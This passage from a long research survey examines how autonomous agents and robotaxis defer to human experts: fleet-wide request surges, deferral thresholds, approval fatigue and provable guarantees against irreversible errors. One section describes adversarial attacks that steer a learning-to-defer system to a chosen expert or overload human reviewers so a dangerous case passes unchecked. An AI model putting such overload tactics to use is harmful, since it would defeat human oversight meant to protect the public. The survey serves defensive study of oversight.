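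The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the cars could usually manage a dark signal, so many of the requests were probably only for confirmation. Waymo said it had introduced these confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. It has started giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it has per car, or when it would have more capacity.

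Two weeks before the hearing, Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that agents reply in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. That average doesn't show how long cars wait on a day like 20 December. Outsiders also can't work out how close the agents are to their limit, because all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*).

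Waymo's cars have since caused trouble on other days when one event affected many of them. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) covered the mayor's call for state standards after gridlock on the Fourth of July. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November when several cars could not get through flooded streets.

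### Requests that arrive together

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 25 operators, each car asks for help once an hour on average, and a reply takes one minute. The operators can answer 1,500 requests an hour. If the cars ask independently, the hourly total will typically differ from 1,000 by only about 32, the square root of the average, so the operators would almost never receive more than 1,500 requests in an hour.

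In a power cut, the cars all request help for the same reason. If requests rise fivefold to 5,000 an hour, the backlog starts to grow by 3,500 an hour. If the cars can keep driving while they wait for answers, the backlog will reach 3,500 requests after an hour, and the newest request will wait another 2 hours and 20 minutes.

If each car instead stops until it gets a reply, the backlog grows more slowly, because a stopped car sends no new requests. The backlog levels off with 700 cars waiting and 300 moving, since 300 cars sending five requests an hour each produce the 1,500 requests an hour that the operators can handle. Each car then drives for 12 minutes and waits 28 minutes for a reply.

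The company would need 84 operators to keep up with 5,000 requests an hour, and they would be idle for 80% of an ordinary day. Copies of one system have the same policy, signals and thresholds, so a situation that makes one copy ask will make the others ask too. A test with a single agent and a single expert, as in YRC-Bench, cannot reveal this problem.

### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

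When experts are busy, a system should save their time for the cases where they add most. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculated how selective it should be. In their model, a language model answers users' queries one at a time and attaches a confidence level to each answer. The system either sends out the answer or puts the query in a queue for experts. A wrong answer costs c_e, a review costs c_exp, and each query in the queue costs c_hold per round. If h is the model's accuracy at this confidence level and b is the number of queries already waiting, the system should defer when

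c_e(1 − h) > M(b).

The left side is the expected cost of the model's mistake. M(b) is the cost of the review plus all the extra waiting that one more query causes. The rule is equivalent to deferring when h is below 1 − M(b)/c_e. A longer queue raises M(b), which lowers this threshold.

In their main experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review 0.25 and a round of waiting 0.03, and the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds. The thresholds are easiest to work out for the last round, when there are no later queries to hold up:

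| Queries already waiting | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |

Earlier in a run, the thresholds are the same or lower. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would go to an expert if the queue were empty, but straight to the user if four queries were waiting. This rule makes sense if a wrong answer causes a moderate, fixed loss. It would be dangerous for a car, which also needs a way to wait safely, an option the model doesn't include.

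The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, and it finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the model got its first few answers at some confidence level right by luck, a system that relied on the average so far might stop sending such answers for review and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that instead uses the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews. In a run of 100,000 rounds, it would treat 16 right answers out of 20 as an accuracy of 24%, and 160 out of 200 as 63%, so it requests more reviews at first and fewer as the evidence builds up.

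The algorithm's regret provably grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds if the model's accuracies are not close to the thresholds, and roughly with the square root of that number otherwise. No algorithm can do much better.

Tests of the algorithm used small Qwen language models on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with agreement among 20 generated answers as the confidence level. Agreement was a poor guide on the medical questions, where the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that took agreement at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm. Taking the queue into account generally made a large difference when reviews took time, and none when they were immediate.

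The method assumes that experts are always right and that each query is independent of the one before. During a power cut, hard cases arrive in a burst, and the model's accuracy at a given confidence level may drop at the same time. The rule would respond to the longer queue by sending out more answers without review when they were least reliable.

### An expert who gives the wrong answer

The more often an expert is wrong, the more doubtful the novice must be before asking is worthwhile, as in the one-step cost rule. But the expert's overall error rate can be misleading. Suppose 5% of cases are hard, and the novice fails on 20% of those. The expert fails on 18% of the hard cases and almost none of the others, so its overall error rate is about 1%. If a failure means a loss of 100 and a query a loss of 3, the expected loss on a hard case is 21 if the novice asks and 20 if it acts alone. Under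 a rule based on the expert's overall error rate, the novice would ask about every hard case and do slightly worse than if it never asked.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car, which was the first vehicle to stop, asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car had been right to stop, so asking for help made the outcome worse. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. This account comes from preliminary findings in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

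All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the bus incident as a reason to doubt this. The assurance is reasonable for some kinds of advice. McNamara describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the path. But the ability to refuse advice protects a car only from dangers it can detect. A car that requests help to determine whether a bus's signals are active has presumably failed to determine this itself, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

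The car can still combine an agent's answer with its own evidence. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time. After one agent says "No", the chance is still 32%, far too high to drive on. If a second agent also says "No", it falls to 2.4%. This calculation assumes that the two agents make mistakes independently. If both are looking at the same blurred image, the second answer adds much less.

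### Correcting the expert instead of obeying

Some experts make consistent errors. The motivating example in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* is a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a random error of about 1 degree on top, which gives an average squared error of 10. Suppose also that the system's own forecasts have an average squared error of 4 and each query adds a penalty of 1. A system that has to use the model's answer unchanged should never query it. If the system subtracts 3 degrees from each answer, the squared error falls to 1 and the total with the penalty is 2, half the error of its own forecasts.

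The system's final prediction is

M + Δ(M − h),

where h is its own prediction, M is the expert's answer and Δ is a correction that depends on how far the two disagree. The system chooses Δ before it buys the answer, using what it has learned from earlier ones. At first the correction is poor, which makes a useful expert look like a waste of money. If the system then stops asking, it never gets the data to improve the correction. The paper's algorithm allows for this by giving extra credit to experts whose corrected answers might still turn out to be good.

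On four streams of test data, three of them based on real weather records, this method had lower total costs than seven methods that used expert answers unchanged. Its costs were 7% lower than the best competitor's on one stream and about 2 to 3% lower on the others. When the cost of a query rose fiftyfold, the system went from asking on 96% of rounds to asking on 0.1%.

The experts were simulated sensors and machine-learning models. The system learned the true value after every round, whether or not it had asked, and its questions did not affect the outcome. Those conditions hold in weather forecasting but usually not for a robot. This kind of correction also can't do much about an expert whose mistakes follow no pattern.

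### How far to trust a guide

*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways for a reinforcement-learning agent to use an imperfect expert during training. The experts were hand-designed controllers for four simulated tasks: regulating water tanks, running a glass furnace, flying an aircraft in a circle and making a robot run. No method was best on all four tasks, and the paper identifies three ways the methods fail.

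One method estimates the value of the expert's action and of the learner's own, then takes the action with the higher estimate. If it keeps choosing the expert's action, the learner's own actions go untried and their estimated values become outdated. On the water tanks, where the expert was almost as good as a learner trained alone, this method scored 239 and the unaided learner scored 243. The effect was small and did not recur on the furnace.

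Another method always follows the expert but lets the learner add a limited correction. This works well with a good expert, but a weak one needs more correction than the limit allows. On the aircraft task, this method scored 3,211, compared with more than 9,000 for the other four.

In a third method, the expert acts alone for the first part of training, and then the learner continues without it. This method had the best score on the aircraft task, 9,651. With a badly tuned expert, its score fell to −6,590, below the −6,099 of a learner with no expert, because the learner started with data from the expert's bad flying.

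Berthelot and colleagues also propose a method that chooses between expert and learner at random, with odds that depend on several estimates of each action's value. For each action, it takes the lowest estimate and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the estimates. Suppose the estimates for the expert's action are 8, 9 and 10, those for the learner's are 7, 7.2 and 7.5, and the penalty equals the range. The expert's action scores 6 and the learner's 6.5, so the learner is more likely to act although the expert's average is higher. With the badly tuned expert on the aircraft task, this method scored −4,745, which was better than −6,590 but still very poor. Even a method that keeps reassessing its expert can therefore perform badly when the expert is bad.

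They advise choosing a method according to how good the expert is, whether a mistake ends the task, and what is likely to go wrong. This advice rests on four simulations and no human experts, but the reversal on the aircraft task is a good reason to test any such system with a deliberately bad expert.

### Attacks on the choice of expert

An attacker may also cause these failures deliberately. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on two-stage systems, which train only the deferral rule, in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. The attacker makes small changes to the input so that the rule chooses badly. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong choice, while a targeted attack steers the case to an expert the attacker has picked.

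Suppose a system scores a specialist at 0.52 and a generalist at 0.48 for a particular scan. An attacker can send the scan to the generalist by altering the image so that the specialist's score falls by 0.03 and the generalist's rises by 0.03. The generalist gives an honest opinion, so nobody who reviews it will see signs of tampering. In Montreuil and colleagues' experiments, such attacks made existing systems much less accurate. Their training method, SARD, kept its performance high under the same attacks and comes with theoretical guarantees.

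Montreuil lists two further aims for an attacker, to raise the cost of queries and to overload human experts. In the queue example, the operators can handle only 500 extra requests an hour, so an attacker could start a backlog by adding half the normal traffic. Overload could be especially useful against a system that lowers its threshold as the queue grows, because an attacker could fill the queue with harmless but uncertain cases and then submit the one that an expert would have stopped.

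### Attention and approval fatigue

Even without a backlog, a person who has seen a long run of harmless requests may start approving them without really checking, a tendency called approval fatigue. Accuracy figures can hide this when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. A reviewer who catches nine of them and makes no other mistakes is right 99.9% of the time, while one who approves everything is still right 99% of the time and works much faster. A random check of 50 decisions would include a dangerous request less than half the time. Mixing known dangerous cases into the queue would show the difference sooner.

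If an expert makes more errors as requests increase, each request makes the answers to all the others less reliable. Suppose that in one hour an agent meets 20 hard cases, which it fails 20% of the time, and 40 easier ones, which it fails 5% of the time. A fresh expert fails on 1% of requests. In the last column of the table, that rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every request in the hour.

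| The agent asks about | Expected failures, expert never tires | Expected failures, expert tires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| The 20 hard cases | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| All 60 cases | 0.6 | 4.2 |

Asking the expert about everything is safest if the expert never tires, but if the expert does tire, it leads to more failures than asking only about the hard cases, even when queries carry no penalty.

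There is little real evidence on how quickly people tire of such requests. Hoque and colleagues' user study measured how interruptions affected people's other work, but not whether people approved requests carelessly.

The robotaxi companies Waymo and Tesla and the driverless truck company Aurora describe their precautions, but none of their letters to Markey gives an error rate or compares the start of a shift with the end. Waymo lets its agents log out when tired and withdraws their certification at once if they make a mistake. It judges them on correctness and handling time, which could reward a quick "yes". Tesla's operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work per shift. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

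### Fewer requests, more experts and safer waiting

The easiest way to reduce the load on experts is to choose requests better. According to McNamara, Waymo's cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. These requests are a useful extra check when operators have time, but they should be the first to be dropped when a queue forms. One answer could also serve many requests, since an operator who knows about a power cut can tell the whole fleet at once.

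The order in which operators answer the remaining requests matters. If 35 of the 700 stationary cars in the queue example are blocking emergency vehicles, 25 operators can answer all 35 in about two minutes by taking them first. Those cars could wait up to 28 minutes if requests were answered in order of arrival. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some of Waymo's cars were blocking each other during the power cut, so operators may need to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car as a separate case will not identify which ones. Smith also suspects that many companies handle excess requests badly, which would make delays longer than the shortage of operators alone would.

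Extra experts help if they are free when the usual ones are not. Waymo can move work between four sites. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its operators are and can call in more of them. It can also reduce the number of cars available to passengers, which works even when there are no more operators to call.

When the available experts change, the system also has to keep learning whom to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for experts whose availability and accuracy both change, for example because clinicians work in shifts and get tired. The method chooses among the experts available at each moment and finds out only whether its own choice was right. To keep learning about the others, it sometimes chooses at random, which is acceptable when sorting images but harder to justify when someone could get hurt.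 Under certain assumptions, its regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so with a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on average regret per round falls tenfold.

When experts are overloaded, more agents depend on their fallback actions, and for longer. Aurora requires that a missing reply not affect a truck's safety, and the truck would, for example, pull off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also look for a place to pull over if they lose contact, yet many stopped in traffic lanes during the power cut. Smith says a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not arguably doesn't belong in the category of vehicles that need no human backup. A fallback also has to be safe when the whole fleet uses it at once, because a street with room for one parked taxi may not have room for fifty.

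Some companies can move a stranded car remotely. Tesla's operators can take control of a car that has almost stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that edges a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though by February 2026 the company had used it only in training. Both methods avoid sending someone to the car, but they take up the time of remote staff, which is already scarce in an emergency.

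## What can be proved about avoiding irreversible errors

Experiments measure how often an agent fails in the conditions tested. That isn't enough for errors that must not happen even once, such as a fatal mistake in surgery, so some researchers have looked for proofs instead. A proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody thought to test. Its practical value depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

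### A risk at every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, treat catastrophe as a risk that the agent runs at every step. At step t the agent sees an input xₜ, which describes its situation, and either takes an action yₜ or queries a mentor, their word for the expert. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is therefore the product

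μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

An agent that has a 99.9% chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. To raise that to 99%, it must keep its average risk to about 1 in 100,000 per step.

Regret in this model is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99% chance of getting through the whole task and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. The agent's regret should approach zero as T grows, and its number of queries should be sublinear in T, so the share of steps with a query should also approach zero. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps and 10,000 in a hundred million meets the query goal, while one that always asks on 1% of steps fails it.

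Ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per step to approach zero. By that standard, a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does very well. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.004%.

The total risk can shrink as the task gets longer because the agent knows the task's length T in advance and adjusts its rules to it. It is therefore more cautious at each step of a longer task.

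The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody doesn't learn how likely a crash was. The agent's only feedback is the action the mentor takes when it asks for help. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) study a similar restriction in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, where a classifier either calls a costly expert or guesses and gets no feedback on the guess.

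Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so the guarantee is useless if the mentor is careless. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### Local generalization

An agent that cannot experiment needs some way to carry over what the mentor showed it to situations it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: if an action was safe in a similar state, it is probably safe here. Let π^m(x) be the mentor's action for input x. The assumption is that, for some constant L and any two inputs x and x′,

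|μₜ(x, π^m(x)) − μₜ(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent, facing x, copies what the mentor did at x′. The right side is L times the distance between the two inputs. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying lowers that chance by at most one percentage point.

Whether this assumption holds depends on how the inputs are encoded. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on two X-rays, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treated size as a single number might break the assumption, while one that placed the two spots far apart could satisfy it.

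The agent must be able to compute exact distances to its earlier queries, though it doesn't need to know L or the encoding. This amounts to a perfect novelty detector, and no practical detector is perfect. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes few pixels, so an agent that measured distance in pixels could copy the wrong action from a state that looked nearly identical.

### Why the general problem is impossible

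Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor, any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case expected regret that approaches 1 as T grows. In the worst case, the agent is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the algorithm knows all of them in advance.

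The proof divides the line into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the safe action can differ between sections. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and rises towards the middle as steeply as local generalization allows. A query in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has never asked for help, and it is wrong about half the time.

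Suppose L is 1 and the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, on a line with 30,000 sections. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 of those sections. In the rest, it takes about 480,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 120,000, but with so many of them, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%.

With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each and be safe from then on. With a million, each wrong action would be so low-risk that the agent would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it were wrong every time. The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of queries but more slowly than T.

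The construction needs a mentor whose behaviour switches from one section to the next with no pattern an agent could learn. Real mentors rarely behave this way, and the positive result comes from ruling such mentors out.

### An ordinary learner with a check on familiarity

The algorithm starts with a set of policies that the mentor might be following and gives each one a weight. At random steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. On the other steps, it picks a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights, to propose an action. This part of the algorithm is a version of Hedge, a standard online learning method.

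Before acting, the agent searches its record of earlier queries for inputs where the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one is within a set distance of the current input, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and records the answer.

Suppose the distance limit is 0.05, and the mentor has gone left at 0.20 and right at 0.70. At 0.22, the agent may go left without asking. If the learner proposes going right at 0.22, the agent asks, because the nearest point where the mentor went right is 0.48 away. An ordinary novelty detector would ignore the proposed action and let the agent go right, because 0.22 is close to 0.20.

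#### Which mentors an agent can learn from

The guarantee needs a set of possible mentor policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. For policies that choose between two actions, it is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the set can produce every combination of actions. Suppose a mentor brakes exactly when the car in front is closer than some unknown distance. At 20 metres, the mentor might brake or not. But no such mentor brakes at 40 metres and not at 20. The same is true of any two distances, so two inputs never allow all four combinations, and the VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

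The Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is the number of mistakes that an opponent choosing inputs one at a time can force on the best possible learner. In the braking example, it is infinite if distances can take any value, because the opponent can keep picking the midpoint of the range where the mentor's braking distance might lie, and each answer still leaves half the range open.

Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, however an opponent chooses the inputs. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be "smooth", meaning random enough that an opponent cannot keep targeting the learner's weak point. For example, a small region of the input space might be at most ten times as likely to come up as under a uniform distribution. These are the standard conditions for online learning without any risk of catastrophe, so if an agent can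 learn a set of policies in that setting, it can also learn them when mistakes are irreversible, provided it has a mentor and local generalization.

#### Few mistakes, each of small cost

The proof has two main parts. The learnability condition limits how many mistakes the agent makes, where a mistake is any action that differs from the mentor's. The familiarity check limits what each mistake can cost. If the agent acts without asking, the mentor took the same action at some input within distance r, so local generalization says that the action is at most L × r less safe than the mentor's choice. With M mistakes, the total added risk is at most

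M × L × r.

A smaller r reduces the risk from each mistake but requires more queries, because the agent needs supporting examples closer together. The rest of the proof shows that, for a suitable r, the total risk and the share of queries approach zero.

The agent needs both parts. Without local generalization, a single departure from the mentor's behaviour could cause an irreversible error. Plaut and colleagues prove that the task can then be impossible, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

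The agent never sees the payoffs, so they cannot affect what it does. The same run of the algorithm therefore satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that meets the assumptions, and nobody has to write down what counts as a catastrophe.

### Environments where actions have lasting effects

In that model, the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, and regret compares its actions with the mentor's on the same inputs. A working robot also has a task to complete, and its actions determine which states it reaches. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent in such an environment, with irreversible actions and no resets, could earn high reward while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) shows that it can.

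The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. Suppose a task lasts a million steps, L is 1, the inputs lie on a line, and a learner that saw the mentor's action at every step would make at most one mistake.

The first reduction lowers how often the agent needs feedback. The agent asks at random on about one step in 32, and the learner sees only those steps. Plaut and colleagues prove that this multiplies the limit on expected mistakes by at most 32, so the agent makes at most 32 mistakes on average.

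The second adds the familiarity check. With a distance limit of 0.001, each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001, and the total added risk is at most about 3.2%.

The third moves from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, with the same algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the agent's shortfall in reward into two parts. Action-based regret measures how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent reaches. State-based regret measures how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have reached. In the Heaven or Hell problem from the opening section, the loss of an agent stuck in Hell is entirely state-based regret.

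Total regret is provably at most (T + 1) times the added risk of catastrophe. In the example, the bound is about 32,000 points out of a possible million, or 3.2%.

This is surprising, because a robot that stands still can avoid many catastrophes while earning no reward. But the guarantee has to hold whatever the catastrophe is, even if it is standing still. The proof can therefore use payoffs that reflect where each action leads and, roughly speaking, count drifting away from the mentor's path as the catastrophe. An agent that rarely drifts away earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. It can't deliberately do better, though, because it learns only from the mentor's actions and never uses the rewards.

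### How many queries this takes

In the catastrophe-avoidance step, the bound on the number of queries grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The share of steps with a query is this number divided by T, or T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constant factors.

| Dimensions | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 10% |
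|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 316,000 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

At a thousand steps a second, 10²² steps would take about 300 billion years. The bound on the added risk shrinks at the same rate as the share of queries, so in ten dimensions, over a million steps, the agent would ask for help on 53% of them and the risk bound would also be about 53%. The earlier paper's settings lead to more queries, 10% in one dimension and 72% in ten, but give a tighter bound on risk.

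The numbers grow so fast because the agent needs mentor examples spread throughout the space. If the examples are 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten, a square takes a hundred, and a ten-dimensional cube takes ten billion. Irreversibility doesn't cause this growth, since Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for regret in environments where every error is recoverable.

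The theorem guarantees almost nothing about a run of realistic length in rich environments, such as those where an agent sees camera images with thousands of pixels or a household robot has to keep track of many objects. It does show that an agent can in principle get nearly as much reward as its mentor would from the same starting point, while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such regret guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states.

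The bound is a worst case, and a robot that stays in a small part of its world would probably need far fewer queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking. An encoding with only a few dimensions would help more, but it would also have to keep dangerous states far from safe ones, and finding such an encoding may be the hardest part of the problem. Plaut and colleagues also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because its set of candidate policies takes a lot of computation to construct.

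### Agents that reason about possible worlds

Two earlier approaches do not use distances. Their agents keep a list of hypotheses about how the world works and use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each one as evidence comes in.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor, Kosoy's term for the expert. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, must have at least some small probability of choosing the best action.

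The agent works in short intervals. At the start of each, it samples a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it considers possible. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions, and the agent proceeds. If the advisor would never take the action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the step and learns from what the advisor does. The agent discards hypotheses once their probability falls below a threshold.

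An agent of this kind can do much better than its advisor. Suppose there are ten safe actions and the advisor picks among them at random. The agent learns from the advisor's choices that all ten are safe, and can then find out which is best. Its average regret relative to the best possible policy approaches zero.

Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the agent plans. With a horizon of about a million steps, and ignoring constant factors, they give an average regret of 3% and 32 delegations, compared with 32,000 queries for the one-dimensional learner. But the constants grow with the number of hypotheses, and going from 10 hypotheses to 1,000 makes both bounds at least 1,000 times larger. A real environment may need far more than 1,000 hypotheses.

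#### Assuming the worst among likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models, as long as it is countable and includes the truth. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened before, so the agent need never see the same state twice. Their agent collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. Suppose it has three models and two options:

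| World model | Probability | Value of option A | Value of option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.75, the agent considers only model 1 and picks A. With β at 0.95, it also considers model 2 and picks B, which is worth at least 0.5 under both models. With β at 0.98, it considers all three models, and both options have a worst case of zero, so it hands the decision to the mentor.

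The agent can also ask the mentor for help when some option looks acceptable. It samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, then estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It asks for help when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking approaches zero and that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's.

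Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Take any such event, for instance a particular kind of explosion. For each one, the agent's list includes a "spoiled" copy of the true world, which behaves identically until the event occurs and gives zero reward ever after. No evidence can rule out this copy before the event happens. If β is high enough to keep the copy under consideration, any action that would cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes the event before the mentor does is at most

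(1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave the spoiled copy at the start. If w is 0.0001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise w, because it gives the agent evidence for the true world and its copies.

As with Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, nobody has to define the catastrophe in advance, but checking whether it has occurred must not take too much computation. The drawback is that the agent treats good new events the same way as bad ones. It can still improve on the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between two actions and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent learns to prefer it.

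The mentor has to avoid causing a catastrophe but doesn't have to recognise one in advance. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person who watches an agent and steps in when needed may miss a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never take themselves.

#### What each guarantee requires

| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Infinitely many, with known distances | Finitely many | No restriction |
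| What the agent knows at the start | A learnable set of policies that includes the mentor's | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Countable lists of world and mentor models that include the truth |
| What the expert must do | Follow a fixed policy that is itself safe | Avoid all traps and sometimes take the best action | Avoid the catastrophe in question |
| Reward | Close to the expert's | Close to the best possible | At least the expert's, from the agent's current position |
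| Speed of learning | Bounded, but slow in many dimensions | Bounded, but slow with many hypotheses | No bound |

Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current position. An agent already in Hell would therefore satisfy it, because the mentor could do no better from there. Only their separate result about new events protects the agent from entering Hell. Plaut and colleagues' regret compares the agent with a mentor who started where the agent started, so it counts the whole loss from entering Hell.

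Bayesian agents also face a computing problem, because updating beliefs over every plausible world model is intractable unless the list of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter present their agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate. All three approaches are also limited by their assumption that the mentor answers every query immediately and follows the same policy throughout, so their proofs don't cover a mentor who tires as the questions accumulate.

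### When the agent can only stop

Some agents have nobody to ask once they are in use, but they may still be able to stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that imitates an expert in one environment and then has to act in another that responds differently. The agent has full demonstrations from the first environment but only the states the expert passed through in the second, like dashcam footage with no record of the steering.

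Many policies may fit the demonstrations equally well. The agent follows one of them and uses a few others as validators, stopping at the first state where any validator would act differently. In CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the coin" both fit the training levels, so a validator that heads for the coin could stop the agent before it runs past it. Goel and colleagues' method selects validators by checking where policies that fit the demonstrations choose different actions along the expert's paths in the new environment. In an ordinary ensemble, by contrast, the members may all have learned to go right.

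The agent provably stops only rarely in the original environment and does nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. These guarantees can require a lot of data. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, a million demonstrations from each environment bring the stopping rate and the relative regret below about 10%.

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no expert to ask. At each step the agent either commits, which means following a policy it already has, or abstains for a reward of 0. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the agent learns what it is only by committing. They assume that the policy works in familiar situations and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

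The first impossibility result shows why such an agent needs caution. Many learning algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose committing earns 1 minus the distance from familiar territory, and the chance that an input lies beyond distance r is 1/r, for r of at least 1. Half of all inputs are then within a distance of 2, where committing loses at most 1. But doubling the distance halves the probability and doubles the loss, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the average loss. An agent that always commits on its first step therefore has infinite expected regret, as does one that waits a fixed number of steps before first committing.

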